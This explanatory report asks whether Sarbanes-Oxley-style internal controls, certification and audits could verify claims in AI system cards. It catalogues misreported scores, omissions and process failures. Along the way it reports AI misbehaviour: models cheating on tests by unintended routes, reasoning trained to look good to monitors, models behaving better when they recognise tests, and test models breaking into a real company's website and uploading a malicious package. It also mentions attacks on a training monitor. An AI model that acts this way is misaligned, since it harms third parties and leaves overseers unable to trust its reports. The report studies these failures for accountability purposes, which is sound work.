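# Internal control frameworks for verifying claims in model cards and system cards

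## What system cards claim and what internal controls do

In model cards and system cards, AI developers describe what a model is for, how it scored on tests, what could go wrong with it and what they have done about those risks. A model card covers one model and can be short. A system card is longer, and frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, publish one with a major release. Customers, regulators and outside researchers use the cards to decide how far to trust a model, but the developer's own staff usually run the tests, write the card and check it.

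Company accounts have the same weakness, because a company's own staff prepare them too. Accountants deal with it through internal controls, which are company procedures meant to prevent errors or catch them before publication. Signatures and outside audits give other people a reason to believe the controls work. Whether any of this carries over to system cards depends on what the cards claim.

### From model cards to system cards

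*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card after researchers had found systematic errors in commercial software for tasks such as face detection. Joy Buolamwini discovered that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and later showed with other researchers that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Customers could not have anticipated these errors because any documentation that came with the software contained very little about how well it performed, or for whom.

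"Model Cards for Model Reporting", by Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed a one- to two-page record to accompany every released model. The template has nine headings: model details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. It centers on test results, which developers were to break down by group (age, sex, skin type) and by combinations of groups, since a system can perform well on women overall and on Black people overall but poorly on Black women. The intended readers ranged from engineers choosing a model to people affected by its decisions, who might use the card to seek a remedy. No heading covers who, if anyone, checked the contents.

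Meta introduced the system card in February 2022, arguing that a product usually runs on several models at once. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, quotes Meta's example of an image classifier that may help flag harmful posts in one system and recommend posts in another. A card for the classifier alone therefore leaves out much of what matters. In *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues counted 22 of Meta's system cards, which cover the AI systems behind Facebook and Instagram.

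OpenAI then used the name "system card" for something closer to a safety report. The system card in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) covers dangers such as convincing but subtly false text and advice on illicit acts. It also describes the company's tests, its use of outside experts and its mitigations, which OpenAI called limited and in some cases brittle. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for standard reporting of test results, notes that the 2018 model card template includes ethical considerations but has no dedicated structure for safety evaluations and risk assessments. Many people still use "model card" for documents that discuss whole systems, according to the glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

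System cards have grown a great deal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is more than 200 pages long and covers seven areas, including cybersecurity and model welfare. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate chapters on biological, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities, on threat modeling and on safeguards.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat describe how a corporate risk team can use a card. The team reads the intended uses to see where the company might incur liability, the test results to estimate how often the system will fail, and the limitations to decide where to put a human check. Mozilla told NTIA that regulators could start an investigation from a card. Some evidence suggests that ordinary users respond to cards too. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyzed about 32,000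 model cards and found that they had a moderate effect on downloads. But the study covered published models in general, so it is limited evidence of how people read a 200-page card from a frontier developer.

NTIA also found the cards hard to compare. Meta broke down LLaMA's training data by source, but for LLaMA 2 it said only that it had used a new mix of publicly available data. Readers cannot tell from such a gap whether the developer is withholding information or does not have it.

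### Four kinds of claim

A long system card contains several kinds of claims, which need different evidence to check. The simplest kind is a measured result. For example, Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, the version with looser safeguards for vetted users, on two long virology tasks that involve designing the whole process of acquiring a pathogen. The model scored 0.81 on one and 0.87 on the other, and Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 as notable. Someone with the test logs and scoring rules could recompute both scores.

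Other claims concern the procedure the company followed. In its summary of risk findings, Anthropic states that it ran all the evaluations in the section on the "final snapshot" of Mythos 5.1, meaning the finished model rather than a version saved earlier in training. Two pages later, it says that it used several snapshots, and that some scores on the tests about known weapons came from an earlier "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual trained-in refusals. Using that version is reasonable, because a model that refuses to answer will score badly even if it knows the answer. The two passages may be compatible if the first covers fewer tests than it seems to. But the virology tasks belong to the group tested on several snapshots, and readers can't tell from either passage which version scored 0.81.

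System cards also describe safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the company's monitoring for misaligned behavior covers all external use in which the model operates other software tools. Checking that claim requires inspecting the running system rather than a test log, and the result may change with the next software update or depend on which configuration is inspected. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of that later model which, with the surrounding filters switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading DNA suppliers' screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so a claim that "the model refuses" would have been true of some variants and false of another in the same few weeks.

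Finally, a developer has to conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic judges that its safeguards make catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons "low, but still not negligible". OpenAI wrote of GPT-5.6, an earlier 2026 model, that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". No log or inspection can confirm such a judgment, because it depends on a view about how much danger is tolerable as well as on test results, procedures and safeguards.

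### Controls, certification and attestation

Suppose a company pays several thousand supplier invoices a year. A clerk could pay the same invoice twice by mistake, or pay a supplier that does not exist and keep the money. For any payment above $10,000, the company therefore requires a second employee to compare the invoice with the original order and the delivery receipt, and the payment software does not release the money until that employee has signed. This is an internal control that prevents errors. The company might add another that catches them afterwards, such as having somebody outside the payments team compare the bank statement with the list of approved payments each month.

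Management certification is a signed statement by named executives that a report is accurate and that the controls behind it work. In the example, the chief executive and the finance chief sign, though neither has looked at the invoices. Signing makes them answerable, which gives them a reason to find out whether the approvals happen.

Control testing has two parts. The tester first considers the design. If a rule requires a second employee to approve a clerk's payments, but the clerk knows that employee's password, the rule gives no protection even if everyone follows it. The tester then checks operation, usually on a sample, by pulling perhaps 25 payments and looking for a signature that predates each payment, from a person with authority to give it, with matching documents behind it. Samples reveal common failures more reliably than rare ones. If one payment in ten had skipped the approval,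 a random sample of 25 would miss the problem about 7% of the time. If one in fifty had, the sample would miss it about 60% of the time.

In auditor attestation, an independent firm examines management's claim about the controls, runs its own tests and publishes a formal opinion. The opinion offers reasonable assurance, which is a high but not absolute level of confidence. An auditor can give a clean opinion in good faith and still miss a fraud, especially if the clerk and the second employee worked together.

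The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 (SOX) made certification and testing compulsory for US public companies, and attestation compulsory for the larger ones. Congress passed it after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Investors cannot check a company's figures themselves, so the act covers the process that produces them. Executives answer for that process by name, management tests it, and an outsider reviews the result.

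For a system card, the equivalent of the payment rule might require a second employee to trace each score to the log of a specific test run on a specific model snapshot before the score enters the draft. If Anthropic had attached the snapshot's name to each score, the question about the 0.81 would not arise.

### Accurate reporting and valid measurement

A complete set of approvals shows that a company ordered a machine, received it and paid the agreed price, but not that the machine was a good buy. Similarly, a system card can truthfully report what the developer did and found even if the test doesn't measure the danger that readers care about.

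Internal controls directly affect whether cards report results truthfully, and cards do contain ordinary mistakes. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a health benchmark, 19 days after publication because a test was misconfigured. The change log of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5 records figures labeled with the wrong model's name. A colleague who checks each number against the settings and logs of its test run before publication has a fair chance of catching such mistakes.

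Validity is harder to verify, as one of Anthropic's own tests illustrates. The test measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that evade suppliers' screening and then assemble into a dangerous virus. Mythos 5.1 met all five grading criteria for one of ten viruses, which fell short of even the "low concern" level, which requires all ten. But Anthropic warns that the automatic grading may reject approaches that would work and pass designs that would not yield a functioning virus, and it plans to drop the test from future cards. Even if an auditor confirmed the score, readers could learn very little from it about whether the model can help somebody make a virus.

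When Anthropic asked chemistry specialists how much Mythos 5.1 would help with a weapon, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and a third gave it a score of 0. An internal control can make sure that the card includes all three ratings, but it cannot determine which specialists were right. Controls also cannot rule out that a model behaves better when it recognizes a test. OpenAI cautions in the Astra card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh this absence alongside the evidence that the model recognizes tests.

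Controls can still help with validity. A company can require its staff to set the passing score before they see the result, have outside specialists review each test, run the test on a version of the model that does not refuse, and report known doubts next to the result. An auditor can check that the company followed these rules. The rules do not make a bad test valid, but they make it less likely to stay in use and easier for outsiders to spot.

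Accounting standards already settle most questions such as whether a payment counts as revenue, so financial auditors can compare the books with the standard. AI safety has no agreed standard for which results show that a model could help build a weapon. The audit firm PwC told NTIA that the lack of a standard reporting framework was one of the greatest barriers to AI accountability.

The gap matters most for judgements of acceptable risk. In November 2026 Anthropic published a card for the next version, Mythos 5.2, and concluded that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to develop novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed with the conclusion but complained that Anthropic had not made clear how high a number would have changed it, and called such assessments "a function of vibes". An auditor could establish that the right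 people had met, seen the evidence and signed, but without a cut-off would have nothing to compare their decision with.

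## System-card claims that proved wrong, incomplete or impossible to check

Nobody has measured how often frontier system cards are wrong. In the samples of AI documentation that researchers have studied so far, outsiders could check the claims less than half the time. Some individual errors have become public, mostly because developers corrected them.

### How many claims outsiders can check

The largest count comes from Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Mahule rated 412 claims about safety, test results and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site for publishing models, and 24 reports by HELM, a Stanford University project that tests language models. On a three-point scale aligned with OECD policy work, Mahule judged 38.1% of the claims well supported and 20.1%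 unsubstantiated, with about 42% in between. Among safety claims, 26.3% were well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. Resampling the data gave a range of 33.5% to 42.8% for the overall share of well-supported claims.

An unsubstantiated claim can still be true. If a developer writes that it tested a model for bias and found no serious problem, but publishes neither the test nor the results, readers cannot check the claim. The sample is also not mainly frontier system cards. Hugging Face hosts models from students and small companies as well as large ones, and many of their cards contain little about safety. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), which covers 100 cards from the site, found that more than 90% described the model's architecture but only about 65% included any safety evaluation, which was often superficial.

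Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* used a smaller sample but came closer to covering the frontier developers, with 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers. Chaudhury checked whether a reader could validate each claim using only what the developer had released alongside it. About 13 claims (21%) passed. The rest usually failed because the wording was ambiguous, the developer had left out part of the test procedure, or outsiders had no access to the material needed to repeat it. Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept, and the sample is small. Even if the claims were a random sample, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way.

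A reader who can repeat a test still needs to know that the model on sale is the one the card describes. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders enough information to confirm that the model they were using was the one tested. DeepSeek, for example, has offered a model under the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 but has replaced the underlying model several times. Customers could try to rerun the tests on the model they receive, but six of the nine companies have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or competitive use in ways that may discourage this.

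One person scored the companies in that study, but a co-author then audited the evidence, and both searched for counterexamples wherever every company had scored zero. They used only public information. The companies may well keep internal records linking each tested version to the one on sale, and an auditor with access to those records could check that link, which customers cannot do.

### Wrong figures, versions and settings

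In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research institute that built the test, published its own result for the released model on April 18, 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). Epoch's figure was about 10% (BusinessGhana, *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*).

OpenAI's December results included both the higher score and a lower one that matched Epoch's. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have obtained the higher score by using better supporting software, allowing the model more computing time, or using a different set of problems (an older release of the test had 180, and the newer one had 290). Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had since optimized o3 for speed, cost and everyday usefulness, Candid.Technology reported. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a separate reasoning test, also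 found the released o3 significantly weaker than the December preview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*.

Epoch AI was not fully independent of OpenAI, which had funded FrontierMath and commissioned 300 of its problems. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch admitted that it had not communicated clearly enough about this. But the connection would have given Epoch a reason to favor OpenAI, so it isn't a reason to doubt the lower score. The 25% score was most likely a real result for a model and settings that customers never got. People can reasonably disagree about whether the announcement was misleading.

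Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the September 3, 2026 launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra and found that OpenAI had changed several figures. The model's hallucination rate, the rate at which it makes things up, was 4.2% in the first copy, 2% three hours later, and 4.2% again by the next evening. The score listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on a mathematics test fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. OpenAI also raised an older model's score on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%, then said it was considering restoring the lower score because the higher one came from a reasoning level that customers cannot buy.

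A spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version, software and test run, and that the changes were fixes to give the best estimate of the available model's performance. Some of the changes favored Anthropic, whose models gained on a health test. The hallucination rate also changed by only about two points, but that halved it. Whether this could be chance depends on the number of questions in the test. The difference would be about four answers out of 200, or about 220 out of 10,000. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that the Astra system card does not give the number of questions.

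Forlini also recalls a 2025 dispute over Meta's Llama 4. Meta denied reports that it had boosted the model's scores by publishing results from an internal version. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results.

Most of the recorded mistakes in system cards themselves are smaller, and they are known because Anthropic puts a dated change log at the front of its cards. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, Anthropic corrected one score from 70.7% to 70.6%. It lowered several others after a better detection method showed that the model had reached some answers by unintended routes, which Anthropic treats as cheating. The largest such change was in the card for the smaller Sonnet 4.6, where Anthropic cut a web search score from 74.72% to 74.01%. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic deleted a quotation from Opus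 4.6 that it had credited to Mythos, and corrected its account of findings by an outside group, Eleos AI Research, to match the latest version of the group's report. The card for Opus 4.8 gave a limit of one million tokens (the units of text a model processes) for a test that had no token limit, as Anthropic noted six days later.

Accountants call an error a material misstatement if it is large enough to change a reasonable reader's decision. These corrections each changed a score by less than one percentage point, so the errors seem unlikely to qualify.

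Anthropic had promised to write a report on sabotage risk, the danger that a model might undermine the people using it, for certain future models. The Opus 4.6 system card first said the promise covered "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5. Five days after the card's release, Anthropic changed this to "all future frontier models", which it said was the original commitment. A week later it released Sonnet 4.6, which it does not count as a frontier model, with a short sabotage assessment instead of a full report. Anthropic gave as its reason that Sonnet 4.6 was no more capable than Opus 4.6 in any way relevant to sabotage. Still, the word "frontier" can determine whether the promise applies to such a model at all.

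The other correction concerns Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion to the Mythos Preview card. The update describes attempts to defeat the system that monitors for bad behavior during training. Three days after publication, Anthropic clarified that its testers had attacked only one key component of that system. Readers of the first version could have concluded that the entire system had withstood an attack.

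A correct description can also go out of date within days. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a safeguard against using the model to develop competing frontier models. Two days later, Anthropic changed how the safeguard worked and rewrote the passages about it throughout the card.

### Missing and late information

In mid-2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the safety tests that seven developers had reported for their leading models. It found no model card for xAI's Grok 3 and no safety evaluations in the launch announcement. Meta's card for Llama 4 mentioned tests on weapons and cyberattacks but gave no numerical results. Google had published a 17-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but said it would release a detailed technical report only once the 2.5 series was generally available, because it considered the current release a "preview". This practice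 lets people use a model for some time before they can read the full evidence about it.

The Future of Life Institute now grades AI companies twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators across six areas, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Two of the areas are relevant to system cards. Risk assessment covers how well a company tests for dangerous capabilities and whether outsiders review the tests, and information sharing covers what the company tells the public and governments.

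| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | D- |

The grades compare what companies do and disclose. The experts did not trace published scores back to test logs, so a company could get a good grade for a long card with wrong numbers. Anthropic has the best grade for information sharing and also accounts for most of the errors in this section, probably because it publishes more results and corrections. There is no correction to count if a company replaces a faulty file without saying so or never publishes the result.

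Anthropic's most serious omission affected its overall risk rating. Its first Risk Report, published in February 2026, rated the risk from its models as very low. Anthropic later found that its bioweapon filters had been off during 133 million chats between its models and the contractors who rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Anthropic's admission that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anthropic raised the February rating from very low to low. It considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the chats were short, but it also concluded that similar undetected problems were now more likely to exist.

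### Failures in training and testing

Some cards are incomplete because the developer doesn't know what happened in training. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering, and developers read it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. This works less well if the reasoning affects the model's rewards in training, because the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that a technical error had exposed the reasoning to the reward system in about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, whose cards had come out two months earlier. The Opus 4.6 card did disclose a separate and much smaller exposure.

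In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research argues that inspecting 100 random samples of the reward system's inputs would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of episodes are faulty, a random sample of 100 will miss all of them only about once in 4,000 tries. But the inspector would have to know that the reasoning was not supposed to be there, and Redwood suspects that miscommunication may have been part of the problem. The smaller error affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, so a sample of 100 would have had less than a 1% chance of including one.

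Redwood, a research group that works on controlling untrustworthy AI, does not treat these errors as typical of Anthropic's safety work, because Anthropic's case for low risk did not rely much on readable reasoning. In its risk update, Anthropic acknowledged errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and wrote that they reflected a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable models.

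OpenAI made the same kind of mistake with several released models and later found it with a new automated system. OpenAI concluded that the training was unlikely to have substantially affected how well people could monitor the models. In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the reviewer agreed with the conclusion but estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the added concern about deploying those models.

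Anthropic's cybersecurity tests went wrong more visibly. In these tests, a model has to break into another machine on a network and retrieve hidden information. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were online. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with the outside company that built the tests. In one case, Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, searched the internet, and broke into the website of a real company with the same name, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In another, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software.

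Anthropic disclosed three such incidents on July 30, 2026. According to The Decoder, it found them by reviewing 141,006 runs of tests built by the company Irregular, after OpenAI had reported an incident of its own. By September the count was four. Anthropic then searched a wider set of transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first filter had flagged, and found no further cases as severe. The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident with Mythos 5 in August, but it had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

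The false statement in these tests was in the model's instructions, which is different from a wrong number in a card. But a developer who reports results from a sealed test is also claiming that the test was sealed, and Anthropic didn't learn that these tests weren't until it reread old runs.

### Which errors a control could have caught

The episodes fall into six types, and several belong to more than one. The last column gives a judgment on whether an ordinary check before publication, or before the test or training run, would have caught the problem.

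| Episode | Type | Who made it public | Could a control have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation credited to Mythos Preview | Transcription error | Anthropic | Yes, by comparison with the transcript |
| o3 on FrontierMath | Wrong model version, disputed interpretation | Epoch AI | Partly: the announcement could have specified version and settings |
| Astra launch figures | Wrong model version or settings | Forlini | Probably, with one approved set of settings |
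| Llama 4 scores | Disputed interpretation, possibly wrong model version | Press reports and LeCun | Only if managers wanted the answer |
| Attack on part of the monitoring system | Omission | Anthropic | Yes, by comparison with the test record |
| Full report on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late disclosure | Google announced the delay | Yes, if release had to wait for the report |
| Contractor chats without filters | Process failure, omission | Anthropic | Only with a complete list of places where the models run |
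| Reasoning exposed in training | Process failure, late disclosure | Anthropic | Very likely for the 8% error, unlikely for the smaller one |
| Cybersecurity tests online | Process failure | Anthropic | Yes, by trying to reach the internet from the test machine |

Transcription errors and wrong versions are the easiest to catch, because someone can look up the correct answer in the company's own records. According to Forlini, separate research teams at OpenAI calculate the scores and send them to a central team for publication, so that handoff is an obvious place for a check. A later section describes how this check might work.

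Process failures are harder to catch than the table suggests. Testing whether a machine can reach the internet takes a minute, but someone has to think of doing it, and Anthropic believed that its partner had dealt with the possibility. A colleague who compared Sonnet 4.6's original web search score, which was later lowered, with the log would have approved it, because the log counted the cheated answers as correct. Anthropic needed a better way to detect cheating, which is as much a research problem as a control problem.

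This evidence does not give an error rate for frontier system cards. The known errors are only those that somebody found and published, and nobody has counted the claims they came from. Mahule's and Chaudhury's percentages are not error rates either, because they cover claims that readers cannot check, and an unknown share of those are accurate. Measuring the rate would require tracing a random sample of claims from frontier cards to the developers' test logs, model versions and deployment records, most of which only the developers can see. It would also require separating minor errors from material ones, since a wrong overall risk rating matters far more than a score that is off by a tenth of a point.

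## How Sarbanes-Oxley makes managers and auditors answer for financial reports

Enron, an energy trading company, hid debts in partnerships that its finance chief ran, and went bankrupt in December 2001. WorldCom, a telephone company, recorded billions of dollars of ordinary running costs as investments, which let it report profits when it was losing money, and went bankrupt in July 2002. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had audited both. At a hearing recorded in the House Committee on Financial Services' *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley* (2025), Representative Brad Sherman put investors' losses from the two collapses at well over $200 billion. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act four days after WorldCom's bankruptcy filing, with three votes against.

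### What the executives sign

Section 302 of the act requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to sign a certificate in every quarterly and annual report. They state that they have read the report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false or misleading statement, and that the figures fairly present the company's finances. They also accept responsibility for the company's internal controls and state that they have evaluated them. Finally, they confirm that they have told the auditor and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the controls, and about any fraud, however small, by people with a significant role in them.

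The words "to their knowledge" protect an executive whose subordinates lied. But the executive also certifies that the company has controls to bring important information to senior management, so "nobody told me" is a weaker excuse than it was before the act. Many companies have division heads sign similar statements to the chief financial officer before each report, though the act does not require this.

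Section 906 adds a shorter certificate from the same two executives, stating that the report complies with securities law and fairly presents the company's finances. An executive who signs it knowing it is false faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the false certification is willful, the limits rise to 20 years and $5 million. Carelessness is not enough for a conviction, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, can still bring a civil case.

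### Management's assessment and the auditor's opinion

Section 404(a) requires the management of every public company to assess its financial controls once a year and publish the conclusion. According to GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, managers cannot call the controls effective if there is even one material weakness. A material weakness is a control failure serious enough to leave a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will go uncaught. In accounting, a "reasonable possibility" is any chance that is more than remote.

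Managers need something to assess the controls against, and nearly all US companies use the framework of the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations (COSO), which five accounting and finance associations set up in 1985. COSO published its *Internal Control – Integrated Framework* in 1992 and revised it in 2013. The framework has five components:

- **Control environment:** whether senior people want accurate figures, and whether staff can tell them bad news.
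- **Risk assessment:** looking for ways in which the figures could go wrong.
- **Control activities:** the approvals, comparisons and software locks themselves.
- **Information and communication:** getting the right records to the people who need them.
- **Monitoring:** checking that the other four still work.

COSO divides its five components into 17 principles. Controls are effective only if all five components are in place and work together. A rule that a second employee must approve large payments, for example, is a control activity. A company could follow that rule and still fail the assessment because nobody had noticed that the risks were now in other areas. The 2013 version also covers nonfinancial reports, so a company could apply it to other kinds of disclosure without rewriting it.

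Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to give an opinion on the controls, except at some smaller and newer companies. The auditor follows *AS 2201*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the act created to oversee auditors. According to the GAO, the board issued the standard in 2007 to replace a 2004 version, partly to remove procedures it considered unnecessary.

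The auditor must use the same framework as management but reach a separate conclusion. Representative Ann Wagner noted at the 2025 hearing that critics call this a "double audit". There is less overlap than that phrase suggests, because the auditor combines the work with the ordinary audit of the accounts and can use some tests by the company's own internal auditors. The auditor may not use the work of someone with little objectivity, however competent. Management must state in writing that it did not base its assessment on the auditor's tests. If managers refuse to sign this and other statements, or stop the auditor from examining something, the auditor must withdraw or decline to give an opinion.

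### The audit committee and whistleblowers

A company pays its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to keep managers happy. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and slightly more for other services. Sarbanes-Oxley bans auditors from selling most consulting to the companies they audit, and it makes the partner in charge hand over the client after five years. Under Section 301, an audit committee of independent directors, rather than executives, chooses the auditor, sets the fee and oversees the work. Committee members may not accept fees from the company beyond their pay as directors.

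The auditor reports every material weakness to the audit committee in writing before publishing an opinion. The auditor must also consider whether the committee's oversight is effective. If it isn't, the auditor must tell the full board in writing and treat the failure as a sign of a material weakness.

At both Enron and WorldCom, employees saw the problem before investors did. Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice president, warned the chairman in August 2001 that the company might "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". At WorldCom, Cynthia Cooper's internal audit team found the false entries. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, audit committees must give employees a way to submit complaints about accounting anonymously. Section 806 protects employees of public companies who report what they reasonably believe to be securities fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. An employee fired for such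 a report has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, and can go to federal court if the department doesn't decide within 180 days. Employees who win can get back their jobs and lost pay. The act also makes it a crime, punishable by up to 10 years in prison, to retaliate against someone for giving law enforcement truthful information about a federal offense.

### From a revenue figure to an audit opinion

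Suppose a company makes 10,000 sales of laboratory equipment a year, totaling $400 million, including $30 million in the last two weeks of December. Its auditor has decided that a $2 million error in revenue would matter to investors.

A company that publishes a revenue figure makes several assertions at once. The PCAOB lists five that auditors look at: that the items exist or the events occurred, that the record is complete, that the amounts are right, that the company has the rights and obligations it reports, and that it presents everything properly. For revenue, auditors usually worry most about occurrence, meaning whether the sales happened and whether the company recorded them in the right year.

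The auditor starts with the accounts as a whole and works down to the assertions most likely to contain a material error, asking "what could go wrong?" for each. For example, if sales staff get a bonus for meeting the annual target, a salesperson who is slightly short in December could record the sale of a machine that won't leave the warehouse until January. The auditor doesn't need to test controls over trivial risks or controls that duplicate one another.

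As a control against recording sales too early, the company has an accountant check each sale against the customer's signed order and the carrier's proof of delivery before it enters the books. The auditor tests the design of this control through a walkthrough, which involves following one sale from the order to the accounts, using the same documents and software as the staff and asking them questions at each step. If salespeople could upload the proof of delivery themselves, the control would have a design deficiency, and there would be little point in checking how faithfully the accountant carried it out.

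If the design is sound, the auditor tests whether the control operates. The auditor could ask the accountant about the comparison, watch the accountant make it, inspect the documents afterwards, or repeat the comparison independently. The PCAOB standard ranks these methods in that order, from weakest evidence to strongest, and asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control works. Repeating the comparison provides stronger evidence than inspecting a signature because it shows whether the signature was justified, not just that someone signed.

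The standard does not set a sample size. Auditors commonly test 25 or more instances of a control that operates every day, and some simple arithmetic shows how much they learn. Suppose the control fails on a fraction *p* of all sales. The chance that one randomly chosen sale shows no failure is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* of them all show none is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To be 90% confident, the auditor looks for the failure rate at which a clean sample would come up only 10% of the time:

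(1 − p)^n = 0.10, so p = 1 − 0.10^(1/n)

With 25 clean instances, *p* is 8.8%, so the auditor can be 90% confident that the failure rate is below about 9%. With 60, that limit falls to about 4%. A single failure in the sample raises these limits considerably.

| Instances tested | Upper limit with no failures | Upper limit with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44% | 68% |
| 25 | 8.8% | 14.7% |
| 60 | 3.8% | 6.3% |
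| 230 | 1.0% | 1.7% |

These limits hold only if the auditor picks the sales at random and the control stays the same all year. A failure rate of 8.8% would still mean that 880 sales a year skipped a proper check. Auditors can accept this because most sales that skip a check are still genuine, and because they also test the revenue figure directly, whatever they conclude about the controls. Software controls need less sampling. If a program blocks every sale that has no delivery record, the auditor can test it once and, in later years, mainly confirm that nobody has changed the program.

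If two of the 25 sales had no proof of delivery, the upper limit would rise to about 20%. A control doesn't have to be perfect to count as effective, so the auditor might look into the two cases or test more sales. If the control still looks unreliable, the company has a deficiency and the auditor must grade it. The least severe grade is a plain deficiency. The next is a significant deficiency, which deserves the attention of the people who oversee the company's reporting. The most severe is a material weakness.

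The grade depends on how likely the controls are to miss an error and how large that error could be, not on whether an error has happened. If 7% of the late December revenue belonged to January, the company would have overstated the year's revenue by $2.1 million, which is over the auditor's limit. Another control might still prevent the worst grade, a material weakness. If the finance chief compares each month's revenue with the forecast but investigates only gaps above $5 million, a $2.1 million error could go unnoticed, so the auditor would still find a material weakness. If the finance chief reliably investigated every gap above $500,000, the auditor might settle on a significant deficiency.

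A material weakness requires an adverse opinion on the controls, and the auditor's published report must identify the weakness. The accounts can still get a clean opinion if, for example, the auditor traces all the late December sales to delivery records and finds that the revenue figure was right. The opinion on controls covers only the last day of the company's financial year. If the company had discovered the problem in June and introduced a better check that ran long enough to be tested, the opinion could be clean even though the control had failed all spring.

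Some frauds would get past all these checks, for example if the chief executive ordered staff to record a false sale. The PCAOB standard states that such orders, like collusion, can defeat controls, and it requires auditors to look for safeguards against them. A later section covers how often the opinions have given warning in practice.

### What the system takes for granted

The auditor in this example could settle the December question because accounting rules already covered it. Under US rules, a company records a sale when the customer gains control of the goods, so the sale of a machine still in the warehouse on December 31 usually belongs to the next year. The PCAOB standard defines internal control by reference to these rules. That definition leaves out the part of an annual report where managers discuss the business in their own words, even though investors read that too. Much of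 a system card resembles this discussion more than the accounts.

Double-entry bookkeeping also helps expose false figures, because a company records each sale twice, once as revenue and once as money the customer owes. An invented sale leaves a debt that nobody pays, and somebody has to explain it or hide it with another false entry. The customer and the bank also keep their own records, which the auditor can ask to see. By contrast, if a developer attaches a test score to the wrong version of a model, no other figure in the model card will conflict with it. For tests that the developer ran itself, usually no outsider has a second copy of the log.

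Financial accounts are in dollars, so an auditor can compare the size of a possible misstatement with a dollar threshold and grade the weakness accordingly. A wrong virology score and an overstated claim about monitoring in a model card have no common unit. An AI developer could set its own thresholds, but two developers would probably choose different ones.

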